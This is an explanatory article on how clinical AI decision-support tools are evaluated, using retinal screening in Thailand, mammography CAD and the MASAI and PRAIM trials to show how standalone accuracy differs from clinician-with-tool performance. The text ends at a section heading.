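# Testing clinicians and AI together: how clinical decision support is evaluated

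## Accuracy of the tool and accuracy of the clinician who uses it

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient but leaves the decision to the clinician. Some programs mark suspicious areas on X-rays, others warn hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), and some newer ones are chatbots that suggest diagnoses. Developers usually measure a tool's standalone performance by running it on stored cases with known answers and counting how often it is right. But patients' care depends on the decisions clinicians make with the tool. The quality of those decisions is called joint performance, and good standalone performance doesn't guarantee it. Clinicians may follow wrong advice or dismiss correct advice, and sometimes the tool gives no advice because conditions in the clinic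 differ from those in which the test cases were collected.

### A retinal screening tool in Thai clinics

Researchers studied Google's tool for detecting diabetic retinopathy both on a test set and in the clinic. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can lead to blindness unless it is caught early. Screening means photographing the back of the eye and having a trained reader grade the picture. Thailand is short of readers. Raumviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2018) report in *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* that the country had 200 retinal specialists for about 4.5 million patients with diabetes, and that a national programme that aimed to screen at least 60% of these patients was reaching fewer than half.

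The same study ran the tool on archived photographs from that programme and had 13 of its regional graders (some general ophthalmologists, some trained nurses or technicians) grade the same pictures. The tool caught 97% of the images with disease serious enough to refer, while the graders caught 74%. It correctly cleared 96% of the images without such disease, compared with 98% for the graders, so it missed far less disease but raised a few more false alarms.

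In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics where the tool was in use. Before the tool, nurses sent the photographs to a distant specialist and might wait ten weeks for an answer. The tool could in principle give one in under ten minutes, but MIT Technology Review's report *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* describes many days when it didn't. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images as too poor to grade. (Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* gives a range of 8% to 39%.) Staff told patients with a rejected image to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. The software also had to upload each picture for processing elsewhere, so slow connections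 made the queue longer; one nurse said her clinic had managed only ten patients in its first two hours.

The system performed well when it worked. In the same report, Beede recalls a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and calls her "unstoppable" with the tool.

The evidence is mixed on whether Google set the quality threshold too high. The nurses often believed that a rejected picture showed a healthy eye. But in the archive test, Raumviboonsuk and colleagues sent specialist adjudicators a sample of images on which the tool and the regional grader disagreed about gradability, and the adjudicators agreed with the tool 71.5% of the time. Human readers also disagree with one another. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* found that the share of images a reader called ungradable ranged from 3% to 27%. The Hospitalist describes an American programme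 in which 42.5% of photographs from primary care were ungradable, against 14.5% from specialty clinics, where a trained photographer took them. A good part of the problem seems to be how clinics take the pictures, which no change to the model's grading would fix.

The researchers changed what happened after the system rejected an image. The protocol had at first automatically referred every patient with an ungradable image, but the team amended it so that an eye specialist reviewed the image and the patient's records before anyone had to travel (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). Others have tried to solve the connection problem. *A Cascaded Edge-Cloud Architecture for Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2026) cites the Thai failures as a reason to do the first sorting on a computer in the clinic and upload only the images that need a finer grade.

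The figures of 97% and 96% showed none of this because the study excluded ungradable images before computing accuracy. The tool, the grader or both had judged 4,595 of the 29,943 archived images ungradable. Excluding such images is common practice. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, a systematic review, cites a count of about 31 studies that did so.

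A larger study found that the tool remained accurate in live use at nine primary care sites. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports that it caught 91.4% of vision-threatening disease, against 84.8% for the retina specialists who re-read every image as a safeguard, with almost the same rate of false alarms. Of 7,651 patients, 31.5% were referred, whether for disease, ungradable images or poor eyesight. A commentary on the study, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (Yuan and Lee, 2022), called the wider benefits "implied but unproven" because nobody had shown that patients kept more of their referral appointments or that specialists had room to see them. The systematic review just mentioned has since found that AI screening does raise attendance. Whether specialists have room depends on the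 local health system.

### What the accuracy figures measure

*Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the disease whom the tool flags, and *specificity* is the share of patients without the disease whom it clears. A tool of this kind produces a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which a score counts as positive. Lowering the cut-off catches more disease but raises more false alarms, so sensitivity rises as specificity falls.

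The *area under the curve* (AUC) summarises that trade-off over every cut-off. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate, and the area beneath it equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Google's tool reached 0.988 on the Thai archive. However, a clinic uses only one cut-off, and a nurse can't tell from a high AUC how many false alarms to expect at that cut-off.

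The clinician probably wants to know the tool's *positive predictive value*, which is the share of flagged patients who have the disease. This depends on how common the disease is. Suppose a tool with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity screens 1,000 people, of whom 60 have sight-threatening retinopathy (6%, about the share that earlier community studies in Thailand found). It flags 54 of the 60 people with the disease and 47 of the 940 people without it, so 54 of the 101 flagged people have the disease, a positive predictive value of 53%. In a specialist clinic where 300 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, the same tool's positive predictive value is 89%.

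Clinicians often confuse a test's sensitivity with the probability that a patient who tests positive has the disease. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mammogram with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in a population where 1% have cancer. Only about 7% of women with a positive result have cancer, but physicians asked for that percentage tend to give the sensitivity, 80%. A doctor who makes this mistake will trust a positive result from a screening tool far more than she should.

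The same arithmetic shows what ungradable images do. Suppose the tool can't grade one patient in five, sick and healthy alike, and the clinic refers all of them. Referrals per 1,000 people go from 101 to about 281, and the share of referred patients who have the disease drops from 53% to about 20%. Sensitivity and specificity, computed on the gradable images, haven't moved at all. (Not all of those extra visits are wasted. The paper on variability among eye care providers notes that about half of patients with ungradable images turn out to have some significant eye problem.)

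### Better than the clinician, or better than the tool

A full evaluation compares three conditions: the clinician alone, the tool alone, and the clinician with the tool. The archive test in Thailand covered the first two, and most published work on such tools covers no more than that. *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination* (Wilson, Natali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the literature on clinical decision tools and found comparatively few prospective studies in real clinical settings. In their view, the important feature of an evaluation is whether people have to respond to the tool's output. Regulators now include the performance of the human-AI team, which the third condition measures, among their principles for medical devices.

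Comparing clinicians alone, the tool alone, and clinicians with the tool tests two claims that are often confused. The first is that clinicians do better with the tool than without it, which would be a reason to give them the tool. The second is that clinicians with the tool do better than the tool alone, which would be a reason, as far as accuracy goes, to keep a clinician on every case. When both claims hold, the result is called complementarity, and pooled results across many experiments suggest that it is the exception. When only the first holds, the clinician lowers the tool's accuracy, and a proposal to let the tool decide some cases alone deserves serious consideration.

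A model can grade retinopathy accurately and still miss other eye diseases, because it doesn't look for them. The work on variability among eye care providers cites a finding that 44.2% of patients in retinopathy screening had some other eye disease.

Google's own researchers ran the full comparison on retinal images. Taly, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading*, had nine ophthalmologists read 1,804 images each, every image in one of three ways: unaided, with the model's grades, or with the grades plus a heatmap of the regions that had driven them. The task was to put each eye into one of five classes of severity, which is harder than deciding whether to refer. For eyes with disease the results were:

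| Condition | Share of diseased eyes in the right class |
|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 47.5% (± 5.6) |
| Model alone | 57.5% |
| Doctor with the model's grades | 56.9% (± 5.5) |
| Doctor with grades and heatmap | 61.5% (± 5.5) |

The results clearly show that doctors were more accurate with the model's help, by about nine points with its grades and fourteen with the grades and heatmap. They don't clearly show that doctors with help were more accurate than the model alone. With only the grades, doctors scored slightly below the model, and their four-point lead with the heatmap is smaller than the uncertainty around it. The table also leaves out healthy eyes, where doctors who had become readier to see disease would do worse. Doctors also took longer to read the images with help.

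The average obscures differences by skill. Medical Xpress (2019), reporting on the same study, says that general ophthalmologists were less accurate than the model unaided and matched it with help. Retina specialists were roughly as accurate as the model unaided and started to exceed it with help. Whether the tool "achieves complementarity" therefore depends on the skill of the clinician using it.

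### Four outcomes when the first answers differ

To see where joint accuracy comes from, one has to know what the clinician thought before the advice arrived. Suppose she commits to an answer, then sees the tool's, then gives a final one. If exactly one of the two first answers is right, four things can happen. von Felten and colleagues use this scheme, which they take from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues:

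| First answers | Clinician accepts the advice | Clinician keeps her own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician wrong, tool right | Correct reliance on the tool; final answer right | Under-reliance; final answer wrong |
| Clinician right, tool wrong | Over-reliance; final answer wrong | Correct self-reliance; final answer right |

Two ratios summarise the table. The first is the share of correct advice that the clinician accepts when her initial judgement was wrong, and the second is the share of incorrect advice that she rejects when her initial judgement was right. Ideally, both would equal 1.

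The table leaves out cases in which the clinician and the tool agreed from the start. These cases give no information about reliance, because her final answer would have matched the advice anyway, and counting them can badly mislead. For example, if a clinician never looks at the screen and is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, while the tool is right on 90% and its mistakes are unrelated to hers, their answers will match in 74% of cases. An audit that counted matches would report that she follows the advice 74% of the time.

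Counting the four outcomes therefore requires a recorded first answer, which clinics rarely collect. In the reader experiment by Taly and colleagues, each doctor saw a given image under only one condition, so the data can be used to compare the groups but not to identify which individual answers the model changed. Even a recorded first answer may not be fully unaided after enough cases. Von Felten and colleagues had 46 lay participants diagnose colds, influenza and dengue before and after seeing advice, and noticed that repeated exposure to the tool could influence the answers people gave before the next piece of advice.

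### A worked example

Take the clinician who is right 80% of the time and the tool that is right 90% of the time, and suppose again that their errors are independent. (The numbers are invented.) Then:

- both are right in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases
- only the tool is right in 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%
- only the clinician is right in 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%
- both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%

Let *s* be the share of right advice that the clinician accepts in the 18%, and *o* the share of wrong advice that she accepts in the 8%. If answers on which the two already agree stand, then

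joint accuracy (in %) = 72 + 18*s* + 8(1 − *o*).

A clinician who ignores the tool has *s* = *o* = 0 and scores 80%. One who accepts half of all advice that contradicts her own judgment, whether right or wrong, scores 72 + 9 + 4 = 85%. One who always follows the tool scores 90%. One who accepts all the right advice and none of the wrong would score 98%.

The clinician who reaches 85% has no ability to tell good advice from bad, and might as well toss a coin whenever she and the tool disagree. Yet she improves by five points, and a study that compared her with and without the tool would report a success. In general, when *s* = *o* the formula reduces to 80 + 10*s*, which lies between the clinician's accuracy and the tool's. Almost anyone should be expected to improve when given a better-informed adviser, but to outperform the tool, a clinician needs some ability to judge its advice.

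How much discernment follows from setting the formula above 90:

72 + 18*s* + 8(1 − *o*) > 90, which rearranges to 8(1 − *o*) > 18(1 − *s*).

The left side counts the tool's mistakes that the clinician corrects, and the right side counts the right advice that she rejects. The tool gives more than twice as much right advice as wrong advice, so she can't make many wrong overrides (an override is any decision against the tool's output). If she rejects all of the wrong advice, she must still accept more than 56% of the right advice. If she accepts half of the wrong advice, she must accept more than 78% of the right advice.

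Overall accuracy gives a missed disease and a needless referral equal weight, although they aren't equally serious, so it helps to do the calculation separately for sick and healthy patients. The Thai archive figures can illustrate this if we assume that the tool and the grader err independently. Among images with referable disease, only the tool would be right in about 25%, and only the grader in about 2%. Even a grader who was never misled by a false all-clear would have to accept over 91% of the tool's correct warnings before the pair caught more disease than the tool does by itself. Among images without disease, only the grader would be right in about 4%, and only the tool in under 2%. On these numbers, a human grader would contribute mostly by dismissing false alarms, but she would risk dismissing real ones too.

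### When both make the same mistakes

Independence is a generous assumption. A blurred photograph is hard for everyone, and a model trained on specialists' grades may well inherit some of the specialists' blind spots. Keep the clinician at 80% and the tool at 90%, and let the share of cases that both get wrong grow:

| Both wrong | Only tool right | Only clinician right | Joint accuracy if *s* = 0.8, *o* = 0.2 | Joint accuracy with perfect discrimination |
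|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent errors) | 18% | 8% | 92.8% | 98% |
| 6% | 14% | 4% | 90.4% | 94% |
| 10% | 10% | 0% | 88.0% | 90% |

In the last row, the clinician is wrong whenever the tool is, so she can't correct its errors and can only do harm by disagreeing. The fairly discerning clinician in the fourth column is almost three points more accurate than the tool in the first row and two points less accurate in the last, even though her habits are the same in both. The coin-tosser scores 85% in every row because shared errors reduce only the benefit of telling good advice from bad, which a coin toss doesn't do.

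There is some evidence that a model helps people less when they make the same mistakes as it does. In an earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues, cited in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), people and the model were wrong on largely the same cases, so showing people the model's confidence did little for their decisions.

Shared errors are also easy to miss in medical data. In the archive test in Thailand, adjudicators settled every disagreement between grader and tool that involved referable retinopathy, but they reviewed only about 5% of the agreements. For the rest, the grade that both had given became the reference answer, so any mistake they shared counted as correct for both. The study reports 96.3% agreement with the adjudicators for moderate or worse disease, so such mistakes were probably rare. But even a few percent of shared errors can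 make a large difference. In the invented example, raising the share of cases that both get wrong from 2% to 6% halves the most that the pair could gain over the tool, from eight percentage points to four, and at 10% the pair can gain nothing.

The formula assumes that clinicians keep an answer when the tool agrees with it, so it leaves out one way they can do better than the table allows. *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* (Sayres and Krause, 2018) shows a retinal image with moderate disease that two of three unaided ophthalmologists had marked as healthy. The model also gave "no disease" its highest score, but it gave some weight to "moderate". All three doctors who saw those scores got the answer right. This is only one image, and the researchers picked it to make a point. Still, a set of scores can prompt a doctor to look again in a way that a single answer can't,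 so some cases that the doctor and the model would both get wrong alone can still be answered correctly.

Developers can also choose which mistakes a tool makes. Inkpen and colleagues asked volunteers on a citizen-science site to decide whether blood vessels in mouse brains were flowing or stalled, over 150 trials, with one of three simulated assistants. The assistants were equally accurate, so a standalone test would have scored them the same, but they differed in the balance between false alarms and misses. The volunteers were better at recognising flowing vessels, so when the assistant erred towards calling vessels stalled, they found its false alarms easier to reject and their accuracy rose. The results also depended on the volunteers' skill. Novices improved without reaching the assistant's level, and the most proficient usually held steady or gained. People about as good as the assistant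 were the least predictable, and some did worse with it than without it. Because the study used volunteers and images of mouse brains, the sizes of the effects won't carry over to a hospital.

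## Mammography: from computer-aided detection to AI-supported screening

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. Screening programmes invite healthy women to have one every year or two, and a radiologist either clears the images or recalls the woman for further tests. Radiologists find about five cancers in every 1,000 women screened, so nearly every image they see is normal. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram (double reading), because the second catches some cancers that the first misses. Most American practices lack the staff and money for this and use one reader.

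### The first generation of software

In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first program for computer-aided detection (CAD). CAD software marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, and the radiologist decides whether a marked spot needs further tests. The early evidence came from laboratories, where researchers measured the programs' standalone performance by running them on selected mammograms with known cancers and counting how many of the cancers they marked.

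Radiologists used computer-aided detection (CAD) to read under 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015). Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms among Medicare patients.

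The first large study of CAD in ordinary practice came out in 2007. Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues examined mammograms from 43 facilities in three states, seven of which started using CAD during the study. After the change, radiologists at those seven found cancer at about the same rate (4.15 per 1,000 mammograms before and 4.20 after) but sent 20% more women for biopsy. NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007) reports the researchers' estimate that for each additional woman whose cancer was detected because of CAD, 156 women had a needless recall and 14 had a needless biopsy.

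The study was limited because only 156 of the women screened with CAD had cancer, too few to measure sensitivity well, and because all seven facilities used the same early product. Two larger studies followed, one of them a 2011 analysis that NEJM Clinician summarises.

| Study | Mammograms | Sensitivity, without → with CAD | Specificity, without → with CAD | Recall rate, without → with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
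| Fenton's 2007 study (seven facilities, before and after) | 429,345 in all | 80.4% → 84.0% (not significant) | 90.2% → 87.2% | 10.1% → 13.2% |
| The 2011 analysis | 1.6 million | no change | 91.9% → 91.4% | 8.4% → 8.9% |
| Lehman and colleagues | 625,625 | 87.3% → 85.3% (not significant) | 91.4% → 91.6% | 9.1% → 8.7% |

Successive studies found fewer extra false alarms with CAD, and eventually none, but they found no gain in accuracy. Lehman and colleagues used only digital mammograms. They repeated their analysis without each radiologist's first year of using CAD, in case the radiologists were still learning, and the results stayed the same.

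After adjustment for differences between the women, the odds of catching a cancer with CAD were 0.81 times the odds without it (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 1.10). At the upper limit of that interval, CAD would raise sensitivity from 87.3% to 88.3%. The data therefore fit poorly with a gain of more than about one percentage point, but they are compatible with a loss of several. Among the 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without, sensitivity was lower with it (83.3% against 89.6%). The researchers advise caution about that result because it comes from a subgroup, and most of these radiologists read only a small part of their mammograms without CAD.

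Other researchers disagreed. A 2008 study by Gromet found that CAD raised a single reader's sensitivity with only a small increase in recalls, as AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* reports. Lehman and colleagues place Gromet's study among those with historical controls, where anything else that changed over the same years can look like an effect of the software.

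The usual explanation for the disappointing results is the number of false marks. Lehman and colleagues consider the most optimistic claim for CAD, a 20% rise in sensitivity. For every 1,000 women, radiologists would find about one extra cancer, but the software would also make 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. A radiologist has to dismiss almost all of these marks to keep recalls at an acceptable level, and may well dismiss the mark on the extra cancer too.

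Radiologists may also trust the software when it marks nothing. In an earlier reader study by Taplin and colleagues, radiologists were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal if CAD had left it unmarked and it contained no calcium deposits. (Experiments with planted wrong suggestions test this more directly.)

The kind of cancer found also matters. CAD was good at marking tiny calcium deposits, which are often a sign of ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that haven't spread beyond the milk ducts and in some women never will. In Lehman and colleagues' data, radiologists with CAD found more ductal carcinoma in situ than those without it (1.2 against 0.9 per 1,000), but no more invasive cancer (2.9 against 3.0).

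### How a reader study works

Much of the favourable evidence on CAD came from reader studies, in which several clinicians read the same cases with and without the tool. The usual steps are these:

1. Researchers collect cases for which they know the right answer, from a biopsy or from long enough follow-up to be confident that a woman had no cancer.
2. They enrich the set, which means including far more cancers than a screening clinic would see.
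3. Several radiologists read every case.
4. In a crossover design, each radiologist reads the whole set twice, once with the tool and once without. Half of them start with the tool. Between the two rounds comes a washout period, usually some weeks, so that they forget the images.
5. The researchers compare the two conditions and estimate how far the result would carry over to other radiologists and other patients.

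Researchers also have to decide when the reader sees the software's output. With sequential display, she records her own answer, then sees the software's marks and may change her mind. Both readings happen in one sitting, so no washout period is needed. But she looks at the image twice, and she might notice something the second time without the software's help. She may also look less carefully the first time because she knows help is coming. Simultaneous display avoids the extra look, but it doesn't show what she would have thought unaided.

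In a typical study, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD) of interval cancers at prior negative screening mammograms*, 19 radiologists read 120 old mammograms that the original readers had cleared. In 31 cases, the woman was diagnosed with breast cancer before her next screening. With CAD, the radiologists' sensitivity for these cancers rose from 32% to 42%, and their recall rate among healthy women rose from 17% to 24%. Seventeen of the 19 radiologists caught more cancers with CAD, and all 19 recalled more healthy women.

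How certain is that ten-point gain? The study reports a chi-squared test on 589 readings of cancers, which is 19 radiologists times 31 cancers. This treats the readings as though they came from 589 unrelated women. But if CAD happens to mark one cancer very clearly, that helps all 19 radiologists at once, and if one radiologist ignores every mark, that affects all 31 of her readings. A proper analysis treats both the readers and the cases as samples from larger populations. In a simple version, the variance of the average gain is

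σ²(readers)/R + σ²(cases)/C + σ²(rest)/(R × C),

where R is the number of readers, C is the number of cancers, and each σ² measures how much the gain varies from one reader to another, from one case to another, or for other reasons.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the standard deviations are 5 percentage points for readers, 25 for cases and 40 for the rest. With 19 readers and 31 cancers, the standard error of the gain is 4.9 points, whereas treating all 589 readings as independent gives about 2. Doubling the number of readers would reduce the 4.9 only to 4.7, while doubling the number of cancers would reduce it to 3.6. A reader study with many radiologists and few cancers is therefore less informative than one would expect from its total number of readings.

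### Why the laboratory result didn't carry over

Enrichment makes reader studies practical. At five cancers per 1,000 women, researchers would need about 6,200 ordinary mammograms to include 31 cancers, and 19 radiologists would have to read all of them. But enrichment also makes a CAD mark more likely to indicate cancer than it would be in practice. In the study of 120 old mammograms, CAD made 340 marks and marked 16 of the 31 cancers, or about one cancer for every 21 marks. In screening practice, Fenton's team estimated about 2,000 false marks for each real cancer. A radiologist who takes every mark seriously will therefore do fairly well in a reader study but would recall far too many women in the clinic.

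Readers also know, or soon work out, that cancer is common in the test set. In another reader study, *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system in full-field digital mammography?*, 30 of the 100 image sets showed a malignancy. Readers who expect cancer this often search differently from those who have just cleared 200 images in a row.

Laboratory readings also don't affect anyone's care, so no woman has a needless biopsy and no radiologist later has to face a missed cancer. Even without CAD, the 19 radiologists recalled 17% of healthy women's cases, about twice the American recall rate and several times the Swedish one. The comparison is loose because these were different radiologists reading difficult cases, but it suggests that they recalled women more readily than most screening programmes would tolerate.

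Laboratory studies didn't always favour CAD either. Lehman and colleagues cite a large reader study of digital mammography in which CAD's marks had no effect on radiologists' interpretations.

### The Swedish trial

Newer programs use deep learning, meaning they learn what cancer looks like from many labelled images. A Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), tested one of them, Transpara, in routine screening at four sites. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes the trial's design.

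The hospital's image archive randomly assigned each mammogram to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, and the second could see the first one's assessment, as is normal in that region. In the other group, Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of examinations fell at each level. One radiologist then read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

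Readers in the AI group always saw the score. They saw marks on suspicious areas only when the score was 8 to 10, which was about 30% of examinations, and only after they had first looked at the images without marks. The designers restricted the marks because they worried about distraction and false alarms, which had been problems with the older software. They also told readers to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false positive.

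The same 16 radiologists read for both groups. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read, so the assignment did not favor either group with better readers. However, the radiologists could see which group's mammograms they were reading.

Lång and colleagues reported a planned safety analysis after the first 80,033 women. Radiologists in the AI group found 244 cancers and recalled 861 women, against 203 cancers and 817 recalls in the control group. That leaves 617 women recalled without a cancer diagnosis in the AI group and 614 in the control group. The AI group needed 46,345 readings, 44% fewer than the control group's 83,231, though this doesn't show how many hours the radiologists saved. The difference in cancers narrowly missed statistical significance, and 22 of the 41 extra cancers were in situ, which left open whether the software, like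 CAD, tended to find the least dangerous disease.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025) reports more reassuring results for all 105,934 women. Screening detected 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive. A review by Sánchez (2026), *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 9% to 51% for the relative increase. The increase is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the widely quoted 29% is only a rough estimate of its size.

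### Interval cancers

A higher detection rate doesn't prove that women are better off. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms, and finding one of these (overdiagnosis) exposes a woman to unnecessary treatment. MASAI's main outcome was therefore the rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. Radiologists overlooked some of these cancers, and others grew quickly after the mammogram. Interval cancers tend to be more aggressive and more often fatal than cancers found at screening. If AI-supported reading catches dangerous cancers earlier, there should be fewer interval cancers.

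Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the result in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*:

| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Interval cancers that were invasive | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to test non-inferiority, meaning that the new method isn't worse than the old by more than a margin fixed in advance, in this case 20%. The interval-cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the control group, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. Since 1.18 is below 1.20, the trial showed non-inferiority. The interval also includes 1, so the trial didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* used the phrase "Fewer missed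 cancer cases", which is true of the counts but goes further than the statistics support.

The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but most of it came from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, and only a little from the 11 fewer interval cancers. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, which gives sensitivities of 338 out of 420 (80.5%) and 262 out of 355 (73.8%). If the control group had also found 338 cancers at screening and still had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 78.4%, more than two thirds of the way to the AI group's figure. Finding overdiagnosed cancers would raise sensitivity as much as finding dangerous ones.

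Randomisation should have given the two groups about the same amount of disease, yet the AI group had about 65 more diagnoses in total. Some of that difference could be chance, and the rest must be cancers that would otherwise have been found later or not at all. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, takes the optimistic view because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is reasonable, but the next screening rounds would be a better test, since the control group should catch up if the AI group's cancers were simply found earlier. In The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*, Lång herself calls for studies of later rounds and of cost-effectiveness. Sánchez notes that none of the three MASAI analyses measured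 deaths from breast cancer.

When the interval-cancer result came out, MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. The other large studies did not randomly assign which women's mammograms would be read with AI support.

### The German implementation study

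The largest of these is PRAIM, published as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. It covered about 460,000 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists still read every mammogram. The software marked some examinations as clearly normal. It also had a feature called the safety net, an alert that prompted a radiologist to look again if she had cleared a mammogram that the software rated as highly suspicious. The alert came after she had formed her own opinion, so it resembled the sequential display of a reader study.

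Radiologists in the AI group found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.7 in the comparison group. They recalled slightly fewer women, 37.4 per 1,000 against 38.3.

But the radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, and an examination counted towards the AI group if at least one of its two readers had used it. If the most perceptive radiologists used the viewer most, the AI group would find more cancers even if the software did nothing. The choice could also depend on how the mammogram looked. To deal with this, the researchers weighted the examinations so that the groups matched on the software's rating and on who had read them. Such weighting can correct only for what the researchers measured, which did not include how well a radiologist was concentrating at the time.

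Even so, PRAIM adds to MASAI by showing what happened when radiologists used AI they were free to ignore in a very large number of examinations. Its 18% rise in detection lies within MASAI's confidence interval. The European position paper cites another non-randomised study in which detection rose by 17% and false positives fell by 32%. The three studies have different weaknesses, but all found more cancers with AI, without much increase in false alarms or recalls.

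### Which part of the workflow produced the gain

In MASAI, screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group than in the control group. A radiologist read every mammogram in both groups, so the trial did not compare the algorithm with radiologists. The groups differed in several ways at once. Most mammograms in the AI group had one reader instead of two. The readers saw risk scores and, on some images, marks, and they had an instruction to recall the highest-risk women. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read from the single-reader list.

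Sorting the mammograms by risk also changed the mix of cases radiologists read. In earlier studies of the same software version, 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. If that held in MASAI's safety analysis, where the AI group had 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, about one in 19 mammograms on the double-reading list showed a cancer, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 on the single-reader list. The double-reading list somewhat resembled the enriched set of a reader study. Radiologists may have found more cancers because the software's marks drew attention to them, because a score of 10 prompted a closer look, or because cancers were less rare on that list.

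Some parts of the workflow may have lowered detection while others raised it. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. In the AI group, about nine in ten mammograms had only one reader, yet detection was 1.4 per 1,000 higher than in the control group. If dropping the second reader reduced detection by the full 0.44, the rest of the workflow must have added more than 1.8. If the software sent nearly all the difficult cases to two readers, dropping the second reader for the others reduced detection very little, and the rest of the workflow added about 1.4. The trial's totals are consistent with both possibilities.

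An older British trial has the same limitation. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) randomly assigned 31,057 women and compared one reader using CAD with two readers without it. One reader with CAD found 87.2% of cancers and two readers found 87.7%, with slightly more recalls under CAD. Because no group had a single reader without CAD, the trial doesn't show whether the software, which had failed in American practice, helped here. One careful British radiologist might have done nearly as well alone.

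To separate the parts, researchers would need more groups. They could, for example, cross the number of readers (one or two for low-risk mammograms) with the display (scores and marks visible or hidden). In a trial with four equal groups, estimating how much the display's effect depends on the number of readers takes about four times as many women as estimating the display's average effect with the same precision, and MASAI already needed more than 100,000 women. It would be easier to run the software afterwards on the control group's mammograms, which the trial deliberately left unscored, and count how many of that group's interval cancers would have received a score of 10.

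Studies with other arrangements help a little. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the software acted as a third reader that could send a case to the consensus meeting. The AI's marks couldn't influence either radiologist's first reading, so any extra cancers had to come from cases the software sent to that meeting.

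This matters little to a screening programme that plans to copy MASAI exactly, because the trial measured the total effect of the change the programme would be making. It matters once the programme changes something. The software has already changed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* found that a newer version of Transpara gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1% with MASAI's version, while the figure for interval cancers stayed at about 45%. Under MASAI's rules the new version would send more cancers to two readers, which should help, but nobody has randomised women to it. An American practice with one reader per mammogram can't use MASAI's 29% to estimate what it would gain from the software, because MASAI's comparison group had two readers.

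The same applies to the proposal to let the software clear low-risk mammograms by itself. MASAI makes that idea more plausible, because one radiologist was enough for 90% of the examinations. But if 10% to 13% of screen-detected cancers have scores below 10, a radiologist reading alone found those cancers, and the trial can't show how many the software would have cleared on its own.

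## Chest X-rays: how radiologists weigh a prediction against their own reading

The MASAI trial couldn't show what radiologists did with the software's output. An experiment on chest X-rays looks at that step by itself. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, varied only the information that radiologists could see, and compared their answers with those of an ideal reasoner who had the same information. (A first version of the paper came out in 2023.)

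### The experiment

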